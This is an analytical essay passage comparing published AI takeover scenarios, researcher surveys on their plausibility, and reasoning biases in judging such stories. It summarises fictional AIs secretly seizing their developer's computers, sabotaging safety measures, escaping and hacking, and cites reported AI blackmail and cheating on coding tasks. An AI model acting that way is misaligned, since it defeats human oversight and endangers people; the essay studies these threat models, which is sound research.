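Some advocates reply that nobody should choose a policy on the basis of one story. Since people can't predict how a takeover would happen, these advocates favor measures that would help in many cases. Their usual example is a pause or slowdown, because an AI that nobody has built can't release a pathogen, hack a power grid or make itself indispensable. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarizes Plan A as arguing that a slowdown would ease the loss of control over AI, the concentration of power and mass unemployment, and give governments more time to respond.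 Larsen, Lifland and Westover likewise give several reasons to slow down now, including weak control of AI systems, poor security and an unprepared society.

Advocates who recommend the same policy for a pathogen as for drones have a good defence against the charge that they pick a mechanism to suit their policy. They gain nothing by choosing one over the other, except perhaps a more persuasive story. Other measures may have broad support for a similar reason. For example, participants in Engagious' focus groups backed six measures whether or not they feared catastrophe.

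But the case for a pause also rests on assumptions, including one about when AI becomes dangerous. If existing models are already dangerous, stopping the development of new ones leaves the dangerous ones running. If danger is still decades away, a pause gives up benefits for little in return. Supporters admit that a pause would have drawbacks, including the loss of America's lead and some risk of authoritarian abuse. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks that stopping and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder. He is more open to "pacing", which means adjusting the speed of development to what institutions can handle, but he complains that nobody knows what it would involve in practice.

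A pause on development also does the least to prevent gradual dependence, because companies can keep handing work to the AI they already have. Plan A permits much of this. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that even with the slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid jobs by the mid-2030s. The plan is meant to spread power widely and keep changes reversible, but someone who fears gradual disempowerment would still want to know who makes the decisions in an economy where so few people work.

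The other assumption is that people can detect cheating, and advocates who agree about the danger can want opposite rules for this. Kokotajlo wants AI companies to be open about "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders can check their work. One critic of Plan A wants to restrict the publication of AI research, because someone might publish a method for producing superhuman AI on modest hardware, and inspecting data centres would then be of little use. Another participant replied that secrecy could also break the deal, since the American and Chinese governments would both know the method and each could use it without the other finding out. A co-author of the plan was open to stricter limits if governments had the will to impose them, but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

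## Whether published scenarios match what researchers think likely

The laws people want can depend on the kind of takeover they imagine, so it matters whether the best-known scenarios are also the most likely. Officials and researchers prepare for the failures they have heard about. Officials who have read only about an escaped superintelligence, for example, might fund better containment but never count how many of their ministry's decisions they have handed to AI. This is a reason to cover each class of scenario roughly in proportion to its plausibility.

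In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" path, in which a superintelligent system causes a catastrophe directly, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions interact and worsen one another, much as in climate change. Someone watching only for a decisive event could miss an accumulative one. A reader of one well-known scenario similarly worried that a vivid story about a single danger misleads people unless the writer keeps stressing that there are others.

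Individual writers don't have to be balanced. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets AI takeover aside because others have already discussed it well, and focuses on other challenges. The paper is one-sided as a result, but it makes the literature as a whole more balanced. A detailed forecast can also be useful without being representative. *AI 2027* points out that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right.

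### What researchers thought in 2020

Judging whether coverage is balanced requires knowing how plausible researchers consider each scenario. Earlier surveys mostly asked how likely a disaster was. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that in one survey from 2012–2014, philosophers of AI and others in speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, and technical researchers put it at around 7%. Such a catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction.

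Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked instead which disaster it would be. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organizations, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then say how likely it was that each of these had happened:

- Superintelligence: a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
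- Influence-seeking: developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and the systems fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- Measurable goals: AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- War: AI makes a war between humans much worse.
- Misuse: someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe.
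- Some other scenario.

The median estimates for the five named scenarios were close together, between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. But few individuals thought the scenarios equally likely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

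Carlier, Clarke and Schuett noted that the superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, although respondents did not consider it more likely. Sixty-nine percent had lowered their estimate of its probability since entering the field. Some of them may have done so only because they came to expect a different disaster to happen first.

Clarke and Martin then used the results to estimate how much of the respondents' probability their seven takeover scenarios covered. Respondents gave an average of 16% to superintelligence, 16% to influence-seeking systems and 18% to measurable goals, about half the total. Because some answers under "other" described variations on these three, Clarke and Martin estimated that the seven scenarios covered between 50% and 75%, and probably closer to 50%. Most of the remaining "other" scenarios had never appeared in public.

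The survey defined a catastrophe "due to AI" too broadly, as one that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently. Taken literally, that includes a nuclear war that a well-behaved AI would have prevented. The survey's scenarios also overlapped, and one of the surveyors advised readers to treat the results only as signposts. The results predate ChatGPT by more than two years, so they show what the field thought before most of the evidence about current AI systems existed.

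### Newer surveys

Field wrote in 2025 that data were still lacking on which scenarios experts find most plausible. Published estimates of the overall danger don't provide those data. For example, Amodei's figure of 10% to 25%, which Amadori and colleagues quote, combines the risk from AI models themselves with the risk from people, organizations and states.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed safety researchers about how AI might cause an existential disaster. Takeover by unaligned AI was the most common answer. Some researchers rejected the assumptions behind it, and others stressed extreme inequality, gradual disempowerment or the collapse of institutions.

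For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed a wider group of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, and could read one another's anonymous reasons and change their answers. They put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years, if companies and governments carried on as usual, at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for the centralization of power, and about 17% for misaligned AI. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so these figures are weak evidence about the chance of takeover.

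When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts for their three greatest concerns, no more than 27% named any single risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity. The experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but could name any risk as a concern. The experts as a group may therefore worry about overreliance more than specialists in it think is warranted, or the severity scale may not measure what worries them.

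At a February 2026 summit on existential risk, 43 of the 59 people who gave their views on priorities wanted their community to work more on the risk of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. The group slightly favored spending less on takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because of those who expected human-level AI to arrive later. They may have felt that misaligned AI already got enough money, so this preference doesn't show that they thought such a takeover unlikely. A critic complained that the organizers had invited people with similar views and given them memos recommending this shift.

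Researchers also disagree on narrower questions. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) asked eight researchers to rank five scenarios in which an AI persuades company staff to weaken its safeguards. The researchers' opinions about which was riskiest were highly mixed.

### Slow and fast accounts

Two of the scenarios in the 2020 survey came from Paul Christiano. In *What failure looks like*, he rejected the "stereotyped image" of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage, and tried to describe failure more realistically.

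In part one, the scenario about measurable goals, figures such as wealth on paper keep improving as AI systems take over more work, but people lose the ability to steer toward what they actually want.

In part two, training produces systems that seek influence but behave obediently at first. The danger builds slowly, but a war, natural disaster or cyberattack can then cause a sudden collapse, in which a few automated systems fail and their failure disrupts others. Afterwards people depend on powerful systems they can no longer remove.

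*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, requires no such breakdown. The paper likens its scenario to one by Critch and Stuart Russell, in which competition drives institutions to automate. Automated companies work faster than those run by people and prefer to trade with each other for that reason, so companies that keep humans in charge lose business. Eventually the automated industries can sustain one another without people, and in Critch and Russell's version humanity dies as a result. Saeri and colleagues describe a related argument about politics, in which workers can strike, customers can go elsewhere and citizens can vote, but these checks weaken when the economy and the state no longer need people's labour or consent.

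Clymer (2025), in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, describes a much faster takeover. An AI called U3 becomes superintelligent, secretly takes control of its developer's computers, sabotages the safety measures and spreads to rival countries. It uses fabricated intelligence to start a war between major powers, then releases engineered diseases, including some made from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. It outpaces the remaining governments from hidden industrial bases, with help from human recruits, and keeps the few survivors in controlled environments.

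The table compares these accounts with four other prominent ones. The sample is hand-picked, and several entries simplify long texts.

| Account | Speed | One AI or many | How AI gains control | How people die | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, best-known scenario | Sudden | One | Rapidly surpasses humans at every task | Not specified | Analysis, alongside many other scenarios |
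| Christiano, part one | Slow | Many | People hand over work to systems with measurable goals | No attack needed | A more realistic picture |
| Christiano, part two | Slow, then a sudden breakdown | Many | Influence-seeking systems survive a crisis | Not specified | A more realistic picture |
| Karnofsky | Slow build-up, then conflict | Many | Hacking, hired helpers and a protected base | Not specified | Showing that AI could win |
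| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Slow | Many | The economy and institutions stop needing people | No attack needed | An alternative to sudden loss of control |
| Clymer | Fast | One | Secret control of its developer, then a war | War and pathogens | A sample of the worst plausible futures |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Fast | One, in many copies | Builds a successor loyal to itself | Pathogens, then drones | Accurate prediction |
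| Sable | Fast | One | Escape and hacking | A pandemic, with molecular machines later | Making the danger feel real |

In four of the eight accounts, a single AI takes over suddenly or fast. The researchers surveyed in 2020 gave that kind of scenario about a third of the total probability they assigned to the three takeover scenarios. The gap between a third and a half means very little with so few accounts, because one or two different choices could close it.

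A clearer pattern is that three of the best-known stories describe a single AI winning fast, while the slow accounts are mostly essays and papers. Clymer's story, *AI 2027* and the Sable chapters are all full narratives with invented companies and dated or ordered events. There are also narratives about slow takeovers or ones involving many AIs. In one of Critch's, many automated companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need, so humanity dies without being attacked. But someone who prefers stories to papers could easily read the three best-known ones named here and never encounter a gradual takeover.

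All three narratives also involve an engineered disease and kill most or all of humanity. Not all researchers expect so many deaths. One AI safety researcher has guessed that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people now alive on average, with a 25% chance of literal extinction. One person at the 2026 summit put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Nobody has polled researchers on which weapon an AI would use, so there is no way to tell whether diseases appear too often in published scenarios.

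The scenarios' reach is even harder to compare than their content. Christiano's *What failure looks like* has a score of 437 and 55 comments on LessWrong, which measure its standing among specialists. The Sable story reached the public through a popular book and a video. Counting accounts treats the post, the book and the video as equal.

### Larger counts of research and news

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They sorted the 12 by outcome because most scenarios combined several mechanisms that they couldn't separate consistently.

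| Outcome | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | 4 |
| Engineered pandemic | 2 |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| War | 1 |
| Cybersecurity incident | 1 |
| Economic disruption | 1 |
| Manipulation of people | 1 |

Two-thirds of these scenarios stop short of extinction, unlike the popular narratives. Stix and colleagues suggest that extinction is hard to describe clearly because it involves many unknowns, or that there may not be many ways to reach it. They also admit that their method may overcount extinction, since the loss is easy to calculate when everyone dies.

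The same method works against slow scenarios. Economists have estimated the cost of pandemics and power cuts, but nobody can easily price a gradual loss of influence. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their review because it was too uncertain, so their count can't show how often researchers write about gradual takeover. They do warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem" whose starting point is hard to identify.

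News coverage has yet another emphasis. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to find and sort the harms described in 12,385 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. The articles came from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and each could fall into several categories. Economic, social and environmental harms appeared in 25% to 45% of each country's articles, and malicious use of AI in 31% to 39%. The category for unsafe or failing AI systems, which includes loss of control, appeared in at most 22% of articles in any country.

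The category that includes overreliance on AI and loss of human agency was the least covered, at 9.3% of articles. The language model was also least accurate on this category when Allaham and colleagues checked its classifications by hand. It might have classified an article about humans gradually losing control of the economy as economic harm instead.

This is evidence against the idea that takeover dominated the news in those years, though the sample ends before *AI 2027* and the Sable story appeared and excludes paywalled articles. Readers' impressions would also have depended on which newspaper they read. In the American part of the sample, right-leaning outlets wrote about AI wiping out humanity, while left-leaning outlets' coverage of unsafe AI was mostly about chatbots with weak guardrails. Neither Allaham and colleagues nor Stix and colleagues counted how often each takeover mechanism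 appears.

### Why fast stories might be more common

One obvious explanation for fast narratives is that they are more dramatic. A sudden takeover has a villain, a deadline and a moment when someone could have stopped it. One critic of *AI 2027* thought the arms race with China overwhelmed the argument about safety, perhaps because the scenario had been rewritten to be more entertaining. Fast takeovers are also easier to write, and ease of writing partly guided the Sable scenario. A gradual takeover involves dozens of institutions and has no single decisive scene.

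AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* says the most discussed extinction scenario appears to be one in which malign AI agents control the future, and it includes both fast and slow versions. Specialists may therefore emphasize AI systems' bad goals more than speed. AI Impacts also lists the shortage of plausible, concrete scenarios as a general reason to doubt the danger. That doubt gives writers an incentive to produce whichever scenarios they can make concrete.

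Caution about dangerous detail explains very little here. A writer worried about helping terrorists would do best to describe economic dependence, which gives them nothing to copy. Yet all three narratives use a pathogen, though caution may be why they leave out instructions for making one.

Fast scenarios may also be more plausible than the 2020 survey suggests. Its respondents had not seen AI systems do much of the work of AI research. Christiano, who wrote the best-known slow scenarios, said in November 2026 that there was a high risk of takeover within three years. If many researchers have changed their minds in the same way, recent stories might match current opinion better than they match the survey.

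Gradual scenarios also have weaknesses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress while humans steadily lose power. But if the economy and the state became fragile enough to collapse, they might stop paying for new chips and power stations, and AI progress could stall while people still had a chance to recover. A defender could answer that the automated part of the economy would keep running, as Critch and Russell expect.

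Drama and plausibility could both explain why published stories feature fast takeovers, and a new survey of researchers would help to separate them. Plausibility would be explanation enough if researchers now thought fast takeovers more likely than slow ones. If they still thought slow ones more likely, drama and ease of writing would look much more important.

### Making coverage more balanced

Writers can offer several endings, as *AI 2027* does, but its two endings share the same events up to October 2027. They show where different decisions might lead, while the kind of AI and the speed of progress stay almost the same. AI Futures Project had hoped that other people would write alternatives, and one reader responded with "An Optimistic 2027 Timeline". Such responses add variety, though anyone who starts from an existing scenario is likely to keep many of its assumptions.

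A planner can cover a wider range of scenarios by choosing what to vary before writing anything, as CFG did when it built five futures from two variables. Someone who read the 2020 survey was working on a larger version, which would divide scenarios into components, such as the speed of progress or the type of AI, and ask experts how likely each option was. There would be tens of millions of combinations, far too many to write up, but planners could use the ratings to decide which clusters are worth writing up.

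Authors can explain their choices, as Yudkowsky and Soares did, but that doesn't tell readers how likely each takeover route is. Publishers could add a label to each story with expert estimates, given as a range because an average would hide the disagreement. For a sudden takeover by a single AI, the label might read: "Of 75 researchers surveyed in 2020, the middle half gave this kind of scenario 5% to 20% of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe." It should also say that these figures apply to the whole class of scenarios, not to the exact events of one story.

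The numbers would depend on which experts the publisher asked. Field found that AI experts fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Many in the first camp would doubt every takeover scenario, fast or slow. A label could give separate figures for safety researchers and other AI experts so readers can see the difference.

Someone would also have to keep the estimates current. The method Saeri and colleagues used would suit this, because experts explain their ratings and can correct misunderstandings between rounds. Whoever runs the survey would need to ask about takeover scenarios specifically, and repeat it often enough that a story published this year isn't labeled with an estimate from 2020.

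## What a reader can infer from a story chosen to persuade

Few takeover stories come with an estimate of how likely they are, so readers have to work out for themselves what a story proves, which depends on what they doubted beforehand. One sound counterexample refutes the claim that AI could never take over, however the author found it, just as one number can disprove a conjecture even if a mathematician searched through a million to find it. But for a reader who already thinks a takeover is possible and wants to know how likely it is, how the author found the story matters a great deal.

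The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman make the same distinction in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They say scenarios can show that an outcome is feasible, but relying on them to judge its probability "can be highly misleading".

A story meant only to show that an AI takeover is possible still needs every step to be possible, so the doubts about diamondoid bacteria matter. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, identifies precautions against many of the steps in the Sable story. Researchers could take Sable's strange new language as a warning, AI companies and biology laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models could read a suspect AI's memories and emails. These objections make the story less likely but not impossible, because people might neglect the precautions.

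Kraus also doubts the setting. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet the story's world has no meaningful AI regulation, and intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers. He thinks people would be more alert by the time AI was that capable. If he is right, the story is a poorer forecast, though a similar takeover could still happen in a world with more regulation.

### The best of ten drafts

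Filtered evidence is evidence that someone has selected before others see it. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Read the Sequences, 2007), Yudkowsky imagines a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one, with the two biases equally likely before any tosses. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. If the speaker picked those three tosses before looking, the odds are now 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker always reports every head, the other seven tosses must have been tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails. The report is the same in both cases, so the right conclusion depends on how the speaker chose which tosses to report.

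Suppose that any draft of a takeover story has a 0.5 chance of looking convincing if the danger is real and a 0.2 chance if it isn't. (These numbers are invented.) A reader starts out 20% sure that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the writer drafts one story and it looks convincing, the reader should multiply the odds by 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5, which gives 2.5 to 4, or about 38%.

Now suppose that the writer drafts ten stories and publishes the best. The reader will see a convincing story unless all ten drafts fail:

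- If the danger is real, the chance of this is 1 − 0.5^10, or about 0.999.
- If it isn't, the chance is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.893.

Dividing the first number by the second gives about 1.12, which raises the reader's estimate from 20% to only about 22%. The published story could be identical to the one in the first case.

| Drafts | Odds multiplied by | Belief after reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 38% |
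| 3 | 1.79 | 31% |
| 10 | 1.12 | 22% |
| 30 | 1.001 | 20% |

This calculation assumes that the drafts succeed or fail independently and that the reader knows how many there were. If all ten are variations on one idea, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the factor rises back towards 2.5. It also stays near 2.5 if the writer picked the story for a reason unrelated to persuasion, such as an editor's request for one about cyberattacks. Yudkowsky and Soares picked Sable's story partly for its plausibility and partly because it was easy to write, so its factor probably lies between 2.5 and the value for ten independent drafts.

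How much a reader can infer also depends on how easily a false story could convince them. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) points out that for many false claims, an ordinary arguer can't make a convincing case. Suppose a computer security expert would find 20% of drafts convincing if the danger were real, but only 1% if it weren't. If an advocate publishes the best of ten drafts and the expert finds it convincing, the odds that the danger is real still rise by a factor of about 9, which moves a 20% belief to 70%. An expert may therefore learn a lot from a story that should barely change a general reader's beliefs.

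Readers would learn much more if writers also reported their failures. With the original numbers, five convincing drafts out of ten should raise a 20% belief to about 70%, while two out of ten should lower it to under 4%. A writer who had two successes and published only one would raise readers' belief to 22%, even though the full record should make them much less worried.

Yudkowsky warns against using this as an excuse to ignore every unwelcome argument. People who already know the best arguments for their own side have no reason to assume that the other side is hiding more that support it. People should be most careful when they are new to a subject and have heard only one side, as when they know about AI takeover only from a video.

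### Why detail can make a story feel likelier

The calculation above assumes that readers weigh evidence perfectly, but in practice they also respond to how a writer tells the story. Each added step makes the full story less likely. If each of five steps has a 0.8 chance given the earlier ones, the full story has a chance of 0.8^5, or about 0.33.

People often judge a specific story to be more likely than a general event that includes it. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students in British Columbia to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Half considered a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and their average estimate was 2.2%. The other half considered an earthquake in California that caused such a flood, and their average was 3.1%. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because an earthquake is only one possible cause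 of a flood.

Experts made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul, 115 participants, many of whom had used scenarios in their work, estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the break together with a Russian invasion of Poland. Both studies used geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from the chance of a break if an invasion happened, and that this higher number raises their estimate for both events together.

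A later replication suggests that the error depends on the material. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, gave 1,032 people descriptions of two invented characters. One was Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about social justice. One group guessed, on average, that 10 in 100 women like her were bank tellers, while a separate group guessed that 19 in 100 were both bank tellers and feminists. The effect did not appear for the other character, James, a dropout from an artistic family. The study used descriptions of people rather than forecasts, so it doesn't directly test the flood result, let alone takeover stories.

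Merely imagining an outcome may also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win. In another experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. Asking students to explain the outcome as well made no further difference, which suggests that the imagining itself had the effect.

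These experiments are weak evidence for a claim about takeover stories. One of the two football predictions showed no effect, and neither experiment seems to have been directly replicated. Carroll also compared people who had imagined opposite outcomes, so a reader who has just finished a takeover story could try imagining, in as much detail, how a takeover might fail.

### Spelling out the possibilities

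A list of mechanisms can have a similar effect to a detailed story. According to Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people judge an event more likely when a description lists the ways it could happen, and less likely when it lists the alternatives. For example, people rate death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" as more probable than death from "natural causes", though the two mean the same thing.

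People might take the extra detail as a hint that the researcher thinks the event is likely. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked participants what percentage of couples had as many children as the last digit of the participant's telephone number. A random digit gives no such hint, but the estimates for the different numbers of children still added up to more than 100%.

Doctors do this too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a woman with abdominal pain to 59 doctors at Stanford. Doctors given two diagnoses and "none of the above" put the chance of gastroenteritis at 31% on average, while those given three additional diagnoses put it at 16%. In Tel Aviv, 52 doctors each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a heart attack patient. The patient could have only one of the four, but the average estimates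 added up to 164%.

Wording also affected what people would do. When medical students read a longer list of possible causes for a patient's fever and headache, the share who would order a brain scan rose from 20% to 32%. Tversky and Koehler both worked on this study, so it isn't an independent test of their theory.

Independent results are less consistent. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* lists a 2025 replication of a related study on how dividing up the possibilities changes people's estimates. FORRT records the outcome as mixed, though the replicators called it mostly successful, with weaker effects. Support theory also predicts that people's estimates for two opposite outcomes add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals above and below 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

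If the effect carries over to AI, a page listing seven ways to seize power will probably worry people more than a one-sentence claim that AI would find a way, and a page listing seven ways to stop it will reassure them. Either list could correct a real oversight, just as a doctor may have forgotten to consider appendicitis. But someone who had already thought of everything on the list shouldn't change their estimate.

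### Hearing it more than once

People also hear about takeover repeatedly and from different sources. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how repetition can spread a belief whether or not it is true. Some people adopt the belief because others seem to know more than they do, and some endorse it in public to avoid disapproval. Each person who repeats it makes the danger easier to call to mind, so the next person finds it more plausible. Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start this process "availability entrepreneurs", and say their motives may be selfish or altruistic.

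Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a site where a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. From 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, campaigned to keep the site in the news, and her group decided to take an adult's and a child's coffin to the state capitol. The government relocated hundreds of families. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up such sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein say that later studies found no abnormal health trends among residents, and that nobody has proved the waste was ever a significant risk to anyone.

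They also say such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. They picked Love Canal because they think that campaign did harm, and they admit in a footnote that a vivid example exploits the habit they are warning about: "We plead guilty!" Their example shows that repeated warnings can mislead the public, but not how often this happens.

The agreement among Clymer's story, *AI 2027* and the Sable story is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, because people in this field read one another's work, and a writer who borrows an idea adds little evidence for it. Social pressure can also hide beliefs. According to Hendrycks, some industry leaders had voiced their worries only in private before the 2023 extinction statement, so their public silence wasn't good evidence that they felt safe.

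Repetition may also distort which dangers people expect. *Judged frequency of lethal events*, by Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, found that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, partly because of how much exposure each cause gets and how memorable it is. A story about a released pathogen is easier to remember than one about a ministry that slowly comes to depend on software.

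### Many paths to one end

Yudkowsky and Soares can accept most of this and still defend their conclusion. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that when nearly all paths lead to the same outcome, people can predict it without knowing the path. Tversky and Kahneman lend some support by saying that when people judge by scenarios, an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps seems more probable than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Someone who finds every takeover story far-fetched could therefore still underestimate the total danger.

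Suppose there are three independent routes to takeover, each with a 0.33 chance of happening. The chance that at least one happens is

1 − (1 − 0.33)^3 ≈ 0.70.

Each route will probably fail, but a takeover will probably happen.

The calculation changes if all three routes need the same premise, for example that advanced AI will have goals that conflict with human survival. Suppose this premise has a probability of 0.3, and each route has a 0.33 chance if it is true and no chance otherwise. The total probability is 0.3 × 0.70, or 0.21. Adding a hundred more routes would bring it closer to 0.3 but never above. To convince someone who doubts the premise, a writer needs evidence for it, because more stories about hacking or pathogens can't raise that limit. Routes can also share a weakness. For example, good monitoring might stop an AI from secretly renting servers and also from stealing passwords.

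Soares has also listed what has to go right for humanity to survive. If survival needs five things that each have a 0.8 chance, multiplying them gives a probability of only 0.33, which makes disaster more likely than survival. So an outcome can look unlikely because someone has divided it into steps. Soares accepts that the true chance of survival is higher than this product, because a world competent enough to meet one requirement is more likely to meet the others. One critic objected that his list assumed, without saying so, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity.

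### The dispute over shared premises

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* disputes premises that Sable's story shares with other stories Yudkowsky and Soares could have told. It doesn't argue that there are too few routes to takeover. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who wrote it, are at the AI company Mechanize and have a commercial interest in the question.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AI alien goals. They compare it to evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction but left people craving ice cream. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply that evolution can only change an animal's genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every number in a model directly. They think training is more like bringing up a child, who usually absorbs the values of the surrounding culture. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite six kinds of bad AI behaviour,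 including blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, as signs of alien drives. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu say all six look human.

This last reply may not help Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu much. Humans have seized power and killed rivals, so a takeover requires only goals that conflict with other people's, not alien ones. Their better answer is that such behaviour is rare in the AI systems millions of people use every day.

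Another shared premise is that people will get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers can test their safety methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must work the first time on AI strong enough to do so. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu expect a long period in between, when AI systems will be about as hard to control as Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world. Developers could find and fix mistakes during that time, as they have with successive chatbots. Clarke and Martin's slower scenarios also include such a period, but in these scenarios people keep deploying AI despite the warning signs.

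In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain that no observation could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness tells people little about its goals, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply that by this reasoning a coworker's homemade cookies might be part of a plot to poison the office. The comparison is strained, since people have long experience of coworkers and none of superintelligence. But if two rival theories predict friendly chatbots equally strongly, friendly chatbots support neither. One reader objected on the Effective Altruism Forum to the paper's insistence on empirical evidence alone. Theoretical arguments can count too, though readers then have to decide how far to trust them.

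Kraus thinks the whole case depends on three unsettled questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would win, and what will happen in the world before superhuman AI arrives. Suppose a reader gives the pessimistic answer to the first question a probability of 0.7, and gives each later one the same probability if the earlier pessimistic answers are right. The chance that all three are right is then about 0.34. That is far below the near-certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but still alarming for an outcome that includes human extinction.

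### Questions for the author

The most useful question a reader can ask an author is what else they considered, including the versions that didn't work. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they threw away a complete draft of *AI 2027* and started again. If they did so because the draft seemed inaccurate, as their stated aim suggests, the published story is better evidence as a result. It would be weaker evidence than it looks if they had replaced the draft because readers found it dull.

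An author's reason for choosing the final story matters as much as the number of drafts. An author may choose a story for its accuracy, its drama or its fit with a proposed law, and often has several reasons. Authors may not fully know their own reasons, but a stated reason at least gives readers something to check against the story.

A reader can find the shared premises by changing the story's details and checking what the takeover still requires. Sable could use drones instead of a pandemic, escape from a different company or begin its attack ten years later. In every version, the AI has goals that conflict with human survival, people fail to correct those goals in time, and nobody stops the AI. A reader who doubts one of these premises should look for evidence about it, because the next story will probably rely on it too.
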